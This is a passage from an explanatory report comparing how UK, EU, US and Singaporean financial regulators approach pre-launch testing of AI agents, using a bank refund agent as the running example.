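Of the announced uses, debt resolution, complaints and agentic payments are closest to a refund agent's work. The FCA listed the firms and the uses separately, so it is unclear which firm is testing payments, or whether its agent can send money without a person's approval. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027.

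### What respondents wanted, and what they doubted

Before the trials began, the FCA asked for views on the plan. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, most of them supportive. Only 15 came from regulated firms. The other 52 respondents included consultancies, technology companies, universities and specialists in AI testing, some of which could gain business from a testing programme. Advai was one respondent.

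Many of the respondents' doubts were about when a system is ready. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether an agent has to match a human or clearly beat one. The same standard is unlikely to work for every workflow, because a needless transfer to staff costs a bank far less than an overpayment.

Some respondents thought firms were too cautious. A few said senior managers hold back because they don't know what counts as the "reasonable steps" that would protect them if something went wrong. One firm reported that people expect an AI system to be nearly perfect even when it would already do better than a person.

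Others doubted that firms could test enough. A few warned that rare, high-impact events are difficult to test for. A small number pointed out that firms usually evaluate models one at a time but increasingly connect them in chains of agents. Respondents also complained that suppliers update large models without telling users, and may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases and margins of error. A bank using such a model can test its agent's behaviour but can't easily find out why that behaviour changed.

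The respondents' requests were more varied:

- common performance benchmarks for finance, with anonymous results from similar uses
- testing requirements that depend on how important a decision is and how much autonomy the system has
- simulations of a crisis, such as a sudden market fall
- a "safe harbour", meaning more lenient treatment for firms that share their test failures
- a separation between the trials and the FCA's supervision of the same firms

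The last two suggestions are about honesty. A bank that finds 40 wrong refunds during a trial has less reason to report them if the FCA might use them against it. But the FCA has to protect the 40 customers, so it can't promise to ignore whatever it learns. A reasonable compromise might be to treat firms leniently only if they report a failure promptly and repay the customers. The FCA said it would consider the suggestions but didn't commit to any of them.

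### What the trials have shown so far

Several large banks are willing to open their AI systems to the regulator through the trials before a full launch, and at least one firm wants to test agentic payments this way. There are no public results yet on how often the systems failed, how many customers they served or how much money customers lost. There is also no public evidence that firms in the trials launched safer systems than they would have alone.

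The FCA published the first lessons on 19 October 2026 in its promised report on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). The report draws its examples from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, supervision and talks with industry. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running through disruption). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the examples include testing results across customer groups and preparing for outages, and they create no new requirements. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also sees a risk of firms depending too much on their suppliers.

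In November the FCA followed this with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents. One expectation is that firms communicate transparently with consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

Examples of good practice can help a bank plan its tests, but they don't show how well the practices work. The evaluation report could add much more if it gives the number of live cases, the definition of a failure, staff error rates on similar cases, and the number of firms that changed or abandoned a launch because of the trial.

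Even detailed results from the 14 firms would be weak evidence about rare failures. If none of them had a serious incident, up to 19% of similar firms could still have one, by the zero-failure bound. The share could be higher among other firms, because these 14 volunteered, were nearly ready to launch and received expert help.

Incident reports may eventually be more informative. EconoTimes reports that Rusu wants firms to include significant AI failures and near misses in their major incident reports. If the FCA also collected the number of cases each agent handled, it could estimate failure rates across many firms, which nobody can do from the few incidents that become public.

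### Testing rules for trading algorithms

The EU has much more detailed testing rules for software that trades. They come from MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, and a technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since 2018. Before an investment firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it has to test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. The firm runs the tests in an environment separate from live trading, and checks that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the launch.

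The firm also sets limits in advance on the value and number of orders, and needs a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Each year it repeats a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Its risk staff write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. Regulators can ask to see the evidence, but they do not normally test the algorithm themselves.

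Several of these requirements address faults like those at Knight Capital. None of them covers the refund agent, because the rules apply only to algorithms that place orders for financial instruments such as shares, but the bank could still follow them voluntarily. If its busiest hour in the past six months had 400 disputes, it would test the agent and the payment system together at 800 an hour. This would reveal delays and duplicate payments under load, but the added load would not help the bank find out whether the agent misreads the claim deadline, because that error can occur at any volume.

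### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest testing requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. A refund agent would not normally be classed as high-risk, but if it also decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, that part of its work probably would be.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before launch against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, without an outside testing body. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, set 2 December 2027 as the latest start date for the group that includes credit systems.

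Article 60 separately covers trials in real-world conditions and applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. A provider that wants to test a high-risk credit system on real people before launch needs a national authority to approve its plan. The trial can last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

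These protections are stronger than those in most canary releases, but they would make a payments trial difficult, because a bank may be unable to recover money it has sent. For an ordinary refund agent, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is probably closer to the testing a refund agent needs. Since January 2025 it has required banks to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent but can be the bank's own staff. The law covers whether systems stay running and secure, so an agent that reliably applies the wrong refund policy could still pass.

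### US and Singaporean guidance

From 2011, US banks followed model-risk guidance that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by qualified people who had not built the model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

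A US bank therefore has no model-risk guidance written for a refund agent, but its regulators still expect it to manage the risk. Consumer law also applies. For example, a card issuer must meet the legal deadlines for resolving billing errors whether a clerk or an agent handles them. A cautious bank could apply the existing guidance to its agent anyway, since independent review is useful even when it isn't required.

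In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover agents. Under the proposal, a bank would list its AI uses and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need more testing and stronger controls. The bank would do this work itself, and the regulator could examine it through normal supervision.

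A second Singaporean document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, came from the country's media and technology regulator in January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to every industry. It recommends testing agents individually and together to check whether they complete their tasks, follow policies and use tools correctly, and then introducing them gradually. Of these texts, it is the closest to a test plan for a refund agent.

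| Rules or guidance | Does it cover a refund or payments agent? | Evidence before launch | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Yes | No fixed test, but the firm has to justify its approach | The firm, then the FCA through supervision |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | No | Tests of behaviour, links to exchanges and stressed markets | The firm's managers, risk staff and auditors |
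| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Usually not, unless it assesses credit | Tests against thresholds set in advance | The provider, while an authority approves real-world trials |
| US model-risk guidance | No, it leaves out agentic AI | None for agents | The bank's own reviewers, for other models |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Yes | Testing in proportion to risk | The bank, with supervision by the regulator |

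### Testing many firms at once

All these rules deal with one firm or system at a time. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to find out how firms would cope with a market shock that AI caused or made worse.

The Bank has already used a suitable method. In 2023 and 2024 it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same imaginary market shock, then combined their answers and asked the firms to respond to the result. This can reveal plans that are sensible for each firm but cannot all succeed, such as several funds expecting to borrow from the same reluctant bank.

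A similar test for agents might start with a failure at a large model supplier on the last working day of the month. Suppose ten banks use that supplier, and each plans to switch to the same backup, which has spare capacity for only three. Each bank's rehearsal would succeed if it rehearsed alone, but in a real failure seven banks would have no working agent and a growing queue of customers. A test of payment agents could also show whether they would all hold back cash at once, as Davidovic and Tourpe fear.

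Such a test depends on firms knowing how their agents would react. In an ordinary stress test, managers describe what they would do. To find out what its agents would do, a bank would have to run them in a copy of its systems, and the results would be only as realistic as the copy. The test could show that a problem is possible without reliably estimating how likely it is.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has also consulted on practices for firms that adopt AI. It cannot make binding rules, but national regulators often use its work when writing rules of their own.

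### Detailed rules or general duties?

With detailed rules, a firm knows what it has to do, and a regulator can easily check whether it has done it. For example, a rule that every refund agent must pass a duplicate-payment test would be easy to follow and would catch a known fault. It would also help engineers who want to delay a launch, because managers could not overrule them.

Detailed rules cover only the failures regulators thought of, so a bank could pass every required test and still launch an agent that refuses valid claims. Rules also become outdated. If regulators had written detailed tests for scripted chatbots in 2022, they would have had little reason to test for instructions hidden in a customer's receipt.

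A general duty covers failures that nobody has predicted. Under the Consumer Duty, a bank that wrongly refuses a customer is responsible whatever caused the mistake. That may be why the Mills Review did not recommend replacing the current framework. According to Freshfields (2026), the review found that the framework is a strong foundation but will come under growing pressure as AI systems act more independently, and recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation.

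But a bank can't tell from a duty about outcomes how much testing is enough, and the regulator may discover a bad decision only after customers have lost money. The threat of punishment can encourage careful testing, but an unclear standard may also stop firms from launching agents that would have outperformed their staff. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act over failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms.

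In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the lobby group TheCityUK reported that the industry is divided. Some of its members want examples based on particular scenarios, while others want further guidance only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem. The Treasury Committee had recommended comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA's October examples met that deadline, but it is debatable whether they amount to comprehensive guidance.

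A regulator could combine the two approaches for refunds by requiring tests for a few well-understood faults, such as duplicate payments, broken spending limits and stop switches that fail, and leaving the rest to the general duty. These tests have clear right answers and would suit almost any agent that makes payments. A required accuracy score would be much harder to defend because the harm an error causes varies so much between workflows.

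### Who should do the testing?

A bank's own staff know its products, its customers and the exceptions that aren't in the policy document, and they can test every day. But they may have promised their managers a launch date, and people who built an agent tend to test for the failures they already had in mind.

Independent testers have less reason to overlook bad results. They may also have seen the same fault at other firms and could compare several suppliers on the same tests. A small bank that can't make a large supplier answer its questions might benefit most, especially if several banks shared the cost.

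Outside testing has its own conflicts of interest. If the bank chooses and pays the tester, a strict tester may lose the next contract. Outsiders also depend on the bank for access and information, and they may accept a definition of success that an experienced disputes clerk would immediately see is wrong. Managers could then take a favourable report as a reason to stop looking for problems.

Independent testers can come from within the company. RTS 6 relies on risk staff and internal auditors, and in their 2011 guidance, US regulators asked for reviewers who had not developed the model. A team from another part of the bank is probably enough for the refund agent, with its £500 limit. An agent that can send large sums to other banks justifies outside testers too.
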